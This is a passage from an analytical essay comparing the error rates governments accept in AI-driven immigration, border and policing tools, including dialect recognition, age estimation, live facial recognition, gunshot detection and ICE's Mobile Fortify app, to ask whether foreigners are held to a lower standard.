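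In its 2022 ruling, the tribunal relied partly on the base rate, reasoning that because thousands of people had cheated, each accusation was plausible from the start. This is sound as probability, but it disadvantages an honest student who sat the test at a corrupt centre.

The tribunal also applied the balance of probabilities, which amounts to a decision threshold of 0.5. Under the cost formula, that threshold implies that expelling an honest student is no worse than letting a cheat stay. But British courts apply the same standard to citizens in civil cases, so the tribunal's use of it is not evidence of a lower standard for foreigners.

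In June 2026 the High Court ruled that the Home Office could not repeat its fraud allegations against two men who had won their appeals years earlier and were now suing for damages. It can still make the allegation against a third man, whose appeal was never heard because, shortly before the hearing, the government gave him permission to stay. According to Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office* (2026), written by the claimants' lawyers, the ruling will make similar claims easier to bring. Several related claims have been settled, but The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024) reports that, ten years after the accusations, the Home Office considered it "too soon" for a general compensation scheme.

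If at most 3% of the accusations were wrong, voice recognition was more precise than Lavender. The Home Office's failure to check how many were wrong is better evidence of a low standard. The National Audit Office saw no sign that it had looked for innocent people among the accused. *English language tests for overseas students* (2019), by the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, found that the department "rushed to penalise students" and was then slow to respond to signs that some were innocent. The committee was "staggered" at how little regard the department had for them. Everyone who needed the test was a foreigner, so the case cannot show whether the department would have checked more carefully if the accused had been citizens.

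### Dialect recognition in Germany

Germany's asylum office, BAMF, has used software called DIAS since 2017 to identify the dialects of people who arrive without a valid passport. An applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes, and DIAS produces a list of probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine Arabic. An official compares the list with the country the applicant claims to come from. DIAS is in routine use, and the European Student Think Tank's *Automating asylum* (2026) reports 7,808 analyses in the first half of 2022.

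The published accuracy figures come from the government. *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* (Manzotti) reports that the recognition rate for Arabic dialects rose from 80% in 2017 to 87% in 2023, while the rate for other languages was 75% in 2022. Asked for the error rate under Germany's freedom of information law, BAMF (2022) gave a recognition rate of about 85% for Arabic and said there was no "error rate" in the sense of the question, because the result was only an indication of origin. An indication can still be wrong, and at 85% about 1,170 of those 7,808 analyses would have been.

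An official also can't tell from a recognition rate how far to trust a result that contradicts the applicant. Suppose that 1,000 people without passports apply and 50 of them lie about their origin. If DIAS recognises 85% of dialects and every mistake points to the wrong country, it would contradict about 43 of the liars and 143 of the honest applicants, so only 23% of its contradictions would be correct. If 300 of the 1,000 were lying, 71% would be correct. BAMF would therefore need to know how often applicants lie to interpret the software's output, which is what the software is supposed to help it find out.

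According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), these errors are more likely to affect people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people whose speech has changed after years in several countries. Many refugees fit these descriptions. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes Mark Liberman, whose research consortium supplied most of the training data, as saying that drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he added that he was no expert on those languages. BAMF added Pashto to the software in 2022 and dropped it in April 2023, but still uses the software for Dari and Farsi.

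BAMF has been slow to allow outside checks. It expected evaluation results in 2018, but in 2022 it was still planning an evaluation. A university in Nuremberg carried out an external evaluation in 2024, but BAMF had not published the results by June 2026. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, judged the office's AI tools expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful.

A wrong result can lead officials to doubt the fact that the rest of an asylum claim depends on. Applicants can dispute the result at their interview and offer other evidence, but they cannot examine how the software reached it or find out how much it influenced the decision. No court case about DIAS was pending in June 2026.

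### Estimating ages and scoring visas

In Britain, unaccompanied child asylum seekers go into the care of local councils, while adults go to shared accommodation or detention. Officials often have to judge age by appearance. In July 2025 the government said it intended to introduce facial age estimation during 2026, subject to testing.

The best public measurements come from the American standards institute NIST, which tested six age-estimation algorithms in 2024. On a large set of visa photographs, the average error was about 3.1 years. An error of that size matters little when most of the people being checked are over 30, but disputes about asylum seekers usually concern people close to 18. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, software with this average error would judge about 40% of children who had just turned 17 to be 18 or older. If officials treated people as adults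 only when the software put them at 25 or older, they would misclassify about 2% of those children, but they would also treat many young adults as children.

Human officials, the alternative to AI here, make many mistakes. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for refugees and torture survivors, collected figures from 70 councils for 2022. These councils received referrals for 1,386 young people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and social workers found that 867 of them, or 63%, were children. The referrals covered only people whom somebody already suspected of being children, so 63% is not the officials' error rate across everyone they assessed. Even so, officials wrongly treated 867 children as adults, and a cautious threshold might have caught some of those mistakes.

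There is even less data on the accuracy of visa risk scoring. The Dutch foreign ministry has used a computer profile since 2015 to sort applicants for short-stay visas, and PRO ASYL, a German refugee rights group, says it rates applications partly by nationality and sex. A 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC found that a high score sent applicants to a slower track with more checks, and that the ministry's own data protection officer had urged it to stop. Applicants can object to a refusal but do not see their score.

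No error rate for this system is public, and the ministry would struggle to calculate one. A false positive is someone the software rated as high risk who would have gone home on time. If the ministry refuses that person a visa, nobody learns whether they would have left. Refusals can also appear to confirm the profile, because officials who look harder at applicants of one nationality will find more reasons to refuse them. The ministry could get a partial answer by granting visas to a random sample of borderline applicants and counting how many overstayed.

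### Lie detectors and other trials

iBorderCtrl, a lie detector for border crossings, never went beyond a trial. The European Union supported it with €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software looked for signs of lying in their faces. In an early test on 32 people, the system was right about 76% of the time. If it were equally accurate for liars and honest travellers, and one traveller in 100 lied, then among every 10,000 travellers it would catch 76 of the 100 liars and accuse 2,376 honest people. About 3% of its accusations would be correct.

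The project tested its technology on volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A reporter for The Intercept took the test at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system rated four answers as false. The volunteers risked very little, so the trial is evidence that the EU was willing to fund research into a dubious idea, but not that it accepted a 24% error rate at the border.

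The EU's planned dialect tool has so far met a higher standard than Germany's. The EU's asylum agency listed a common platform for language assessment among its flagship projects (EUAA, 2023). The Dutch immigration service, IND, leads the development with the agency's support. According to IND's *CELIA*, the tool will be ready in 2028 at the earliest, and only if tests show that it gives reliable results. IND accepts that the tool counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act and does not claim the exception for preparatory tasks. It also says that officials should not use the quick AI result as expert evidence, and that any refusal that depends on language needs a full analysis by a human specialist. If IND keeps to this, the tool will be a counterexample to the idea that states deploy whatever they have when only foreigners are at risk.

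India is developing a speech tool that puts citizens at greater risk. In January 2026 the government of Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, said it was working with the engineering institute IIT Bombay on AI that would identify suspected Bangladeshi migrants by their speech. The tool reportedly had a success rate of about 60%, but it was unclear what that measured. The task may be impossible to do well, because nearly 100 million Indians speak Bengali and some dialects are spoken on both sides of the border. If the tool classified 60% of Bangladeshis and 60% of Indians correctly, and 50 of every 1,000 Bengali speakers it checked were Bangladeshi and the rest Indian, it would flag 30 Bangladeshis and 380 Indians.

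A system designed to identify foreigners can wrongly flag citizens. Human Rights Watch reported in 2025 that India had expelled hundreds of Bengali-speaking Muslims to Bangladesh, including some Indian citizens, so a wrong flag could lead to a citizen's expulsion. A state that adopted such a tool would be accepting errors against its own people, though they would belong to a minority with limited political influence.

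### Missed boats

Surveillance of the border itself can also harm foreigners by missing them. If a drone, aircraft or coastal tower fails to recognise a boat in distress, the people on board may drown. This reverses the effect of the discount weight. The false positive is now a wasted rescue trip, which the state pays for, and the false negative falls on foreigners. The threshold for sending help becomes

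C_FP / (C_FP + w × C_FN).

Suppose failing to respond to a sinking is 99 times as bad as sending a rescue boat needlessly. A state that counts everyone equally should send a boat when the chance of distress exceeds 1%. If it gives foreigners a tenth of the weight it gives its citizens, it waits until the chance exceeds about 9%. Giving foreigners less weight therefore leads a state to demand stronger evidence before a rescue, whereas in targeting it leads the state to act on weaker evidence.

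In the 2023 shipwreck near Cutro, Italy, the sensors worked, but people failed in how they interpreted and acted on the information. On the evening of 25 February, an aircraft of Frontex, the EU's border agency, spotted a wooden boat heading for southern Italy. The crew could see only one person on deck, but thermal readings suggested that there were more below. Frontex passed this on to the Italian authorities, who sent police patrol boats. These turned back in rough seas, and no rescue operation followed. The boat broke up the next morning, and at least 94 people died. The sensors would have passed a test based on this case, much as Maven would have in Barisha.

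Neither Frontex nor the American border authorities publish how often their surveillance systems miss people in danger. The available American figures cover only broken equipment. NBC News reported in October 2024 that, according to an internal memorandum, about 150 of the 500 cameras in the Border Patrol's main tower system on the southern border were broken. When a broken camera misses someone dying of thirst, that is also a false negative, but an accuracy test of the software would not count it.

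Software that predicts migration is easier to check because governments can compare its forecasts with the number of people who arrive. Researchers working with the EU's asylum agency have published a model that forecasts asylum applications up to four weeks ahead. But accurate forecasts of applications don't show that a system can predict where a particular boat will need help.

### Do officials correct the software?

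Authorities usually defend these systems by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Under a German bill on AI in migration administration (Bundesrat, 2026), staff would remain fully responsible for examining and deciding each case. The British test shows that human review can matter. ETS's listeners rejected more than 24,000 of the software's matches, and without their review the Home Office might have cancelled far more visas.

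Those listeners could hear the evidence themselves, whereas a German asylum official sees a list of percentages. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF does not train its staff properly in how DIAS works and where it fails, and cannot say precisely how they weigh its reports. The government has said that results can neither confirm nor refute a claimed origin, but BAMF tells staff in an internal instruction, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, that the analysis can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin.

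Critics allege that officials rely on the software too much. FIfF (2020), an association of German computer professionals, says that officials treat a mismatch as a sign of attempted deception. Opposition members of the Bundestag cited press reports that staff had used the software for languages it did not cover. These allegations don't establish how common such mistakes are. BAMF could settle much of the argument by publishing how often officials reject applicants whose claims don't match the DIAS result, and how often courts uphold those decisions.

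The second defence, that human officials also make mistakes, is stronger. Germany adopted DIAS after Franco A., a far-right German soldier, posed as a Syrian refugee and received protection. DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* reports that the government's refugee commissioner said at the launch that the technology would have exposed him. It might have, but he had spoken French to the officials, and an Arabic interpreter would have exposed him too. IND makes a better case for automation when it points out that nobody corrects the errors or measures the biases of interpreters who informally judge an applicant's origin. A tested tool could improve on that. To find out whether DIAS does, BAMF would have to test the software and trained linguists on the same recordings of speakers whose origin it had confirmed.

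Authorities also argue that faster decisions help applicants. They do help someone with a strong claim and a correct result, since waiting years without the right to work is itself harmful, but they can hurt someone whose result is wrong. Under the EU's new asylum rules, people from countries whose citizens rarely receive protection go into a border procedure with fewer safeguards. Manzotti expects language software to influence who enters that procedure, and notes that applicants can have a disagreement recorded during the initial screening but cannot stop the process. A Syrian the software mistook for an Egyptian could then get a much faster decision, with less opportunity to show that the software was wrong.

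## What error rates have been accepted in domestic policing?

The most complete error figures for any of the three uses come from live facial recognition in London. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force scanned over three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and had ten false alerts. Officers spoke to six of the ten people for under five minutes each and did not stop the other four, and no false alert led to an arrest.

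### Ten errors in three million faces

Ten errors among three million people is a false positive rate of about 0.0003%. The College of Policing's benchmark of 0.1% would have allowed 3,000 errors. The error rate per alert was also low, at about one in 200. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were correct.

The system did far worse in its early years. The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* reported that 98% of alerts were false. In 2020, when the force moved from trials to routine use, 87.5% were false, according to the South East Londoner, a local news site. That figure is based on very few alerts, because the force used the cameras only a few times that year. But the force began routine use after trials in which four in five matches were wrong, by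 the University of Essex researchers' count.

The Metropolitan Police sets its facial recognition match threshold at 0.6 or higher, typically 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software on volunteers for a 2023 study. At 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower settings, it wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often.

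The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra face is one more that a passer-by might resemble. At a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory measured about one false alert per 60,000 people with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. One per 6,000 would have meant 500 false alerts in London. The force probably had far fewer mainly because it usually ran the system at a stricter threshold of 0.64.

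Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe a University of Cambridge experiment for Essex Police, which uses different software. The researchers had 188 actors walk past working cameras, and the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist. Crowds and bad camera angles may explain some of the misses, but a lower threshold would have caught more people. A force that accepts many misses to keep wrong stops rare gives considerable weight to the people it might stop wrongly.

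### Eight of the ten were Black

According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, eight of the ten people the London cameras wrongly flagged were Black. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Computer Weekly lists several areas where the force used the cameras in 2024, and the highest Black share of the population in any of them was 40%. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about 1% of the time. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if the share were around half or higher. The imbalance is therefore hard to dismiss, although the force may have used a different comparison.

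It doesn't prove that the software is biased. If Black people are overrepresented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more faces to be confused with, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the South East Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. Whether the cause was the software or the watchlist, the system was accurate overall, but most of its few errors fell on Black Londoners.

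### What the court decided

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, had a worse experience than the six people in the force's report. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson says they held him for 30 minutes.

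Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The police had started reviewing their policy in March and replaced it that September, and they agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over the original claim. The two claimants then challenged the new policy, arguing that it left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to look for. They lost in April 2026. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, held that the policy contained enough constraints. For example, a "crime hotspot" has to be in the top quarter of small areas in its police district for crime or growth in crime.

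The High Court did not decide whether the error rate is acceptable, though the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the judgment a victory for public safety. The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of the technology, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the court also refused to admit expert reports that dealt partly with the system's effectiveness. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

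Besides the cameras' errors, Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that they are a tool of mass surveillance, that Parliament has never passed a law to govern them, and that most people they flagged were not wanted for arrest. The arrest figures are consistent with that last complaint, since the 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests. But the complaint concerns who is on the watchlist rather than the software's accuracy, because the list also includes people who have to obey court orders. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, but all 30 could have been correct matches.

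The Metropolitan Police is expanding its use of live facial recognition. Its pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon produced one false alert while more than 470,000 people passed, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from the pilot and plans for similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

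### The same technology at railway stations

The British Transport Police used an algorithm already tested for the Metropolitan Police, but got very different results. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches* (Big Brother Watch, 2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives the final figures as more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false match and no arrests, at a cost of £320,000.

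The British Transport Police's trial scanned half a million faces in six months and produced one alert, which was wrong. Its error rate was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's per face scanned, but 100% per alert. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, half a million faces should have produced about 340 correct alerts. Either very few people on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were running, or the cameras missed them. In August, the British Transport Police announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that the trial would continue until November. One wrong alert in six months does little harm, so the better argument against the extension is that the money and the scanning achieved nothing.

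An earlier German trial had a much higher false positive rate. In 2017 and 2018, the federal police tested facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station by using it to search for volunteers among passers-by. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (Friedrich, Antes and colleagues, 2020) reports average false positive rates of 0.67% in the first phase and 0.34% in the second, or one passer-by in 150 and one in 294. At those rates, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 20,000 or 10,000 false alerts instead of ten. In January 2020, Germany's interior minister dropped a plan to let the federal police use the technology at stations and airports.

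### Wrongful arrests

Facial recognition has done more harm when detectives have used it after a crime. They take an image of the culprit, often from a poor security camera, and search a database of thousands or millions of photographs for similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software can still return the innocent people who look most like the culprit.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched the security footage to an old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had seen the thief only in the footage. This sort of check adds very little, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the person in the video.

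That June, Detroit's police chief defended the department's human review by saying that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. Despite that review, officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Detroit kept the software, but Williams's 2024 settlement bars its police from making an arrest based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows one without independent evidence. The city also had to audit past cases in which facial recognition had helped police get an arrest warrant.

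The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition matches. It also found 15 departments that had arrested suspects without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Eight arrests are few compared with the number of searches, but the count includes only cases where someone discovered the software's role. No national error rate exists, because police departments don't systematically record the results of their searches.

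Britain has had a similar case. Police forces there had reported no wrongful arrests from custody-photograph searches as of November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. A few months later, Wilding and Booth reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after the software confused him with someone else of South Asian heritage.

### Predicted crimes and suspected gunshots

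Some police forces have bought systems whose predictions are nearly always wrong. The company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that predicted which type of crime would occur in which small area during which shift. In 2023 the news outlet The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) were correct. Officers had not patrolled any of the places in these predictions, so patrols had not deterred the predicted crimes.

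A low success rate is partly unavoidable, since burglaries on any one block in a single shift are rare. An earlier trial in Los Angeles, by researchers including PredPol's founders, found that the software predicted crime better than police analysts did. But Plainfield's police hardly used the predictions and dropped the service. Los Angeles and several other cities had already abandoned it, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

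In 2013 Chicago's police piloted a list of 426 residents whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot than a comparison group, though they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police kept developing the list and retired it only in 2019.

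Chicago also used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects possible gunshots and alerts police to their location. The city's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of them. New York City's comptroller audited that city's use of ShotSpotter and found that 13% of the alerts in June 2023 were confirmed as shootings.

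The remaining alerts were not all false, since a gunman may leave before the police arrive and officers may not find the cartridge cases. The manufacturer, SoundThinking, says the system is 97% accurate, but this figure relies on police reporting errors, and officers who find nothing on a dark street may not know that an alert was false. The true precision could be anywhere between these figures. False alerts can be dangerous because officers arrive expecting an armed person. In January 2024 a Chicago officer responding to an alert fired at, but missed, a boy who had been setting off fireworks.

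| System | A flag counted as correct if | Flags not shown to be correct | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police cameras, 2024–25 | the person was on the watchlist | 0.5% | expanded |
| British Transport Police cameras, 2026 | the person was on the watchlist | 100% (one alert) | trial extended |
| ShotSpotter, New York, June 2023 | police confirmed a shooting | 87% | contract renewed |
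| ShotSpotter, Chicago, 2020–21 | police found evidence of a gun crime | 91% | switched off in 2024 |
| Geolitica, Plainfield, 2018 | someone reported the predicted crime | over 99% | dropped |

These measures differ too much to rank, but they show that there is no single domestic standard to compare with Lavender's reported 10% error rate. Police have used systems with far higher rates of wrong or unconfirmed flags, sometimes for years, in cities where most residents are citizens. New York renewed its contract after seeing the audit.

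### How errors at home come to light

Most of these figures exist because somebody outside the police could demand them or had a reason to look. Williams and Thompson knew the police had the wrong person, and they could find lawyers and sue. Chicago's inspector general and New York's comptroller had legal access to police records. Journalists obtained internal documents about the British custody-photograph software. The Metropolitan Police published its own figures during a public argument over whether it should use the cameras.

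Problems can stay hidden for a long time. British police chiefs learned of the bias in the custody-photograph software in September 2024, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, only found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner. Suspects may never learn that a face search led the police to them. In the Dutch benefits scandal, thousands of families struggled for years to get anyone to believe them.

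Outside scrutiny has changed some systems. Essex Police paused its cameras after finding a possible bias, then commissioned further research and revised its procedures before deciding to resume. In the Cambridge experiment, four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. An army could run the same kind of test on its own software, but foreign regulators and newspapers, such as those in Iran or Somalia, cannot make it publish the results.

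A living suspect with a lawyer is more likely to expose an error than the relatives of someone killed in a remote village. A count of known mistakes will therefore tend to make domestic policing look worse, and targeting better, than they are.

### A street stop and an air strike

A false alert in London does vastly less harm than a wrongly chosen target in Gaza. At under five minutes each, the six people whom officers stopped lost less than half an hour between them. A man of 35 who could have expected to live another 40 years loses about 350,000 hours if an army kills him by mistake. (This leaves out Thompson's distress, as well as everyone else in the man's house.)

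The errors also occur at different stages. A camera alert starts a check, and the officer can settle most doubts by looking at the person or asking for identification, but a mistaken strike can't be undone. It would be fairer to compare errors at the point where serious harm begins, which in London is the arrest. None of the 962 arrests followed a false alert. Even allowing for chance, this suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of arrests would follow a false alert, compared with the 10% error rate reported for Lavender.

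But the two systems also do different jobs. Facial recognition checks whether two pictures show the same person, while Lavender estimated whether someone belonged to an armed group, which is much harder to predict or verify. Chicago's list of people likely to be involved in shootings is a closer match, and it performed badly too. The Israeli army used Lavender to choose people to bomb, though, while Chicago's police used their list to decide whom to visit with warnings and offers of help.

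Comparing two uses of the same technology would be more informative. POST reports that the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement command, whose targets include people in breach of deportation orders, is due to expand its use of live facial recognition at British ports. If the command published its thresholds, watchlist sizes and false alerts, outsiders could check whether it accepts more errors than the Metropolitan Police does.

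## Is it foreignness or something else that lowers the standard?

Lavender's reported error rate was much higher than that of the London cameras, but the two systems did different jobs, and Lavender was used in a war while the cameras were used in peacetime. Either difference could explain the gap, even if nationality played no part.

If armies use targeting software almost only on foreigners and police use cameras mainly on citizens, more examples of these systems would not separate the effect of nationality from the effect of war. Cases that break this pattern are more useful, such as a citizen whom the state kills in a war, a counterterrorism tool that it uses on its own population, or one app that scans both citizens and foreigners.

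Five other explanations compete with foreignness, and each makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreignness | Under the same system, citizens get a stricter standard than foreigners | Errors hit citizens too, and the rules stay loose |
| Different law in war | The standard changes when a state treats a situation as war, even if the people at risk are the same | A state treats citizens and foreigners differently in the same war |
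| Urgency | States accept more errors against citizens in an emergency and tighten up afterwards | Loose standards persist without an emergency |
| Missing ground truth | Standards are higher wherever errors are easy to check, including for foreigners | A state could easily check for errors but doesn't |
| An adversary who hides | Errors rise wherever the people sought disguise themselves, whatever their nationality | Standards stay loose when nobody is hiding |
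| Political weakness | Citizens without influence fare as badly as foreigners, and foreigners with powerful allies fare better | A citizen with no political support gets protections that foreigners lack |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Political weakness is especially hard to separate from foreignness, because foreigners usually cannot vote.

### One app for citizens and foreigners

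Mobile Fortify, the phone app that US immigration agents use to scan faces in the street, is a good test because agents often don't know whether someone is a citizen until they have scanned them. The app searches government records for a matching face and returns a name and immigration status. According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

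This uncertainty about who is foreign should protect foreigners, as long as the state cares about its mistakes on citizens. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a wrong flag does nine times the harm of a miss, and that the state gives harm to foreigners a weight of 0.1 and harm to citizens a weight of 1. If everyone it might wrongly flag were foreign, it would act on any match at least 47% likely to be right. If half of them were citizens, the average weight would rise to 0.55, and the state would need a match to be at least 83% likely to be right.

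The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, removed several protections before introducing the app. Its 2023 directive on face recognition banned "indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". The department's announcement of the directive said that agents could not take enforcement action based on a face match alone, and that citizens could opt out of face recognition used for purposes other than law enforcement. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed with three American citizens, alleges that the department rescinded the directive in February 2025 and dropped a 2016 policy on privacy in mobile apps at about the same time.

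Agents began using Mobile Fortify that spring. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the department had approved the app after dismantling its own central privacy reviews. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published no separate privacy assessment. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that ICE relied on a 2019 document that covered face and fingerprint data only for people the agency already knew, not strangers agents met in the street.

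These changes reduced protection for citizens as well as foreigners. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes a department document that allows agents to use the app on people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that nobody can refuse a scan and that the department stores the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

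### Two wrong names and a "definitive" match

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, agents used a facial recognition app to scan a detained woman twice. The app returned two different names, both wrong, according to a border official's testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. WIRED reported that the app did not show the agent a confidence level for a match, so the agent had to compare the faces by eye.

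ICE had told members of Congress that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. British police apply a much higher standard to custody-photograph searches, where nobody is supposed to act on a match alone. A birth certificate is independent evidence, even though it can be forged or borrowed, and an agent who ignores it loses the easiest way to discover that the app is wrong.

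The size of the database makes wrong matches more likely. In testing, the London cameras gave one false alert per 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, or one per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, comparing a single face with the 1.2 billion images that Bloomberg News describes would produce about 20 false matches. This is not an estimate of Mobile Fortify's error rate, because the app must use a stricter threshold or search fewer images, and many of the images show the same people. But good results with a short watchlist are little evidence of how accurate an app will be when it searches a huge database.

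The department has told reporters that the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high matching threshold and draws on a limited set of immigration records. It has not published the threshold or an error rate. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean more than 100 wrong names.

Missing ground truth is a poor excuse here, because the person is alive and in front of the agent, and the department could check a sample of matches against fingerprints, passports and court records.

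### Did errors on citizens change the rules?

Immigration agents have used facial recognition on many Americans. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on a video of Border Patrol agents using it on teenagers outside an Illinois high school. Mubashir Khalif Hussen, a 20-year-old citizen, says in a lawsuit that agents seized him in Minneapolis in December 2025 and tried to scan his face while he told them he was American. They drove him to a federal building and let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport card. It is unclear whether the app returned a wrong answer or none at all.

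None of this seems to have led the department to tighten its rules. Instead, ICE planned a version of the app for officers outside the federal government, which is believed to be based on Mobile Fortify, according to an internal document described in Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. In April 2026 the department confirmed to Congress that agents had "collected information to identify individuals" in connection with protests against ICE, according to EPIC.

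The courts have not ended the practice either. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy" as well as patrols and warrantless arrests. Ellis's *Opinion and Order* (2026) dismissed the case on 30 November because the plaintiffs sued after the Chicago operation had largely ended and could only speculate about future misconduct. It did not decide whether the scans were legal. According to Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, Ellis added that she "does not condone" the government's conduct and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to file again.

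An earlier court order in Oregon could reduce the harm from wrong matches, though it covers arrests rather than scans. NHPR's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) reports that a judge ordered agents in the state to stop arresting people without a warrant unless they were likely to escape. The government appealed in April, according to Yoder's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* (2026).

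Mobile Fortify is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the foreignness explanation, in which a state tightens a system once it starts making mistakes about citizens. Political weakness explains the case better, since the citizens most exposed were protesters and people whom agents took for immigrants. But the app exists to find foreigners, and the department might not have approved it on these terms for checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, for example. Safeguards that cover only citizens can also fail citizens, because when the software decides who is a citizen, a wrong match can remove the protection just when the person needs it.

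Citizens do have one advantage in the lawsuits. EPIC's case relies largely on the Privacy Act of 1974, which protects citizens and permanent residents. If agents scanned a foreign student on the same street, the student generally couldn't use that law to see or correct what the department had recorded.

### The airport gate

The United States deliberately treats citizens and foreigners differently at its airports. The border agency photographs passengers on international flights and compares their faces with passport and visa pictures. Citizens can decline and have an officer check their passport instead. If they agree to be photographed, the agency says it deletes the picture within 12 hours. It can keep a foreigner's photograph for up to 75 years. Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, it can also require almost all foreigners to be photographed when they enter and leave the country.

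This is a clear difference in privacy, but there is little sign that the agency accepts lower accuracy for foreigners. The same software compares both groups' faces, and the agency has announced no looser threshold for foreigners. An officer checks the passport of any traveller the software fails to match. In 2018 the department's inspector general found that the early system was up to six times as likely to reject citizens as foreigners. Foreign visitors tend to have more photographs on file, from visa applications and earlier trips, which makes them easier to recognise.

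Even if error rates were equal, an error could do more harm to a foreigner than to a citizen. The government has to readmit a citizen once it has established who they are, but it can refuse a foreigner, who may then lose a job or a university place. A state that weighed harm to everyone equally would therefore need stronger evidence before using a match to act against a foreigner.

Citizenship alone does not explain these rules, because the purpose of a face scan also matters. At airport security checkpoints, where the aim is to check that passengers match their documents, the government lets both foreigners and citizens decline a scan. The border agency deletes a citizen's photograph within 12 hours if it is taken at the gate, but a photograph of the same citizen can be stored for 15 years if an agent takes it outside with Mobile Fortify.

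### Killing a citizen in Yemen

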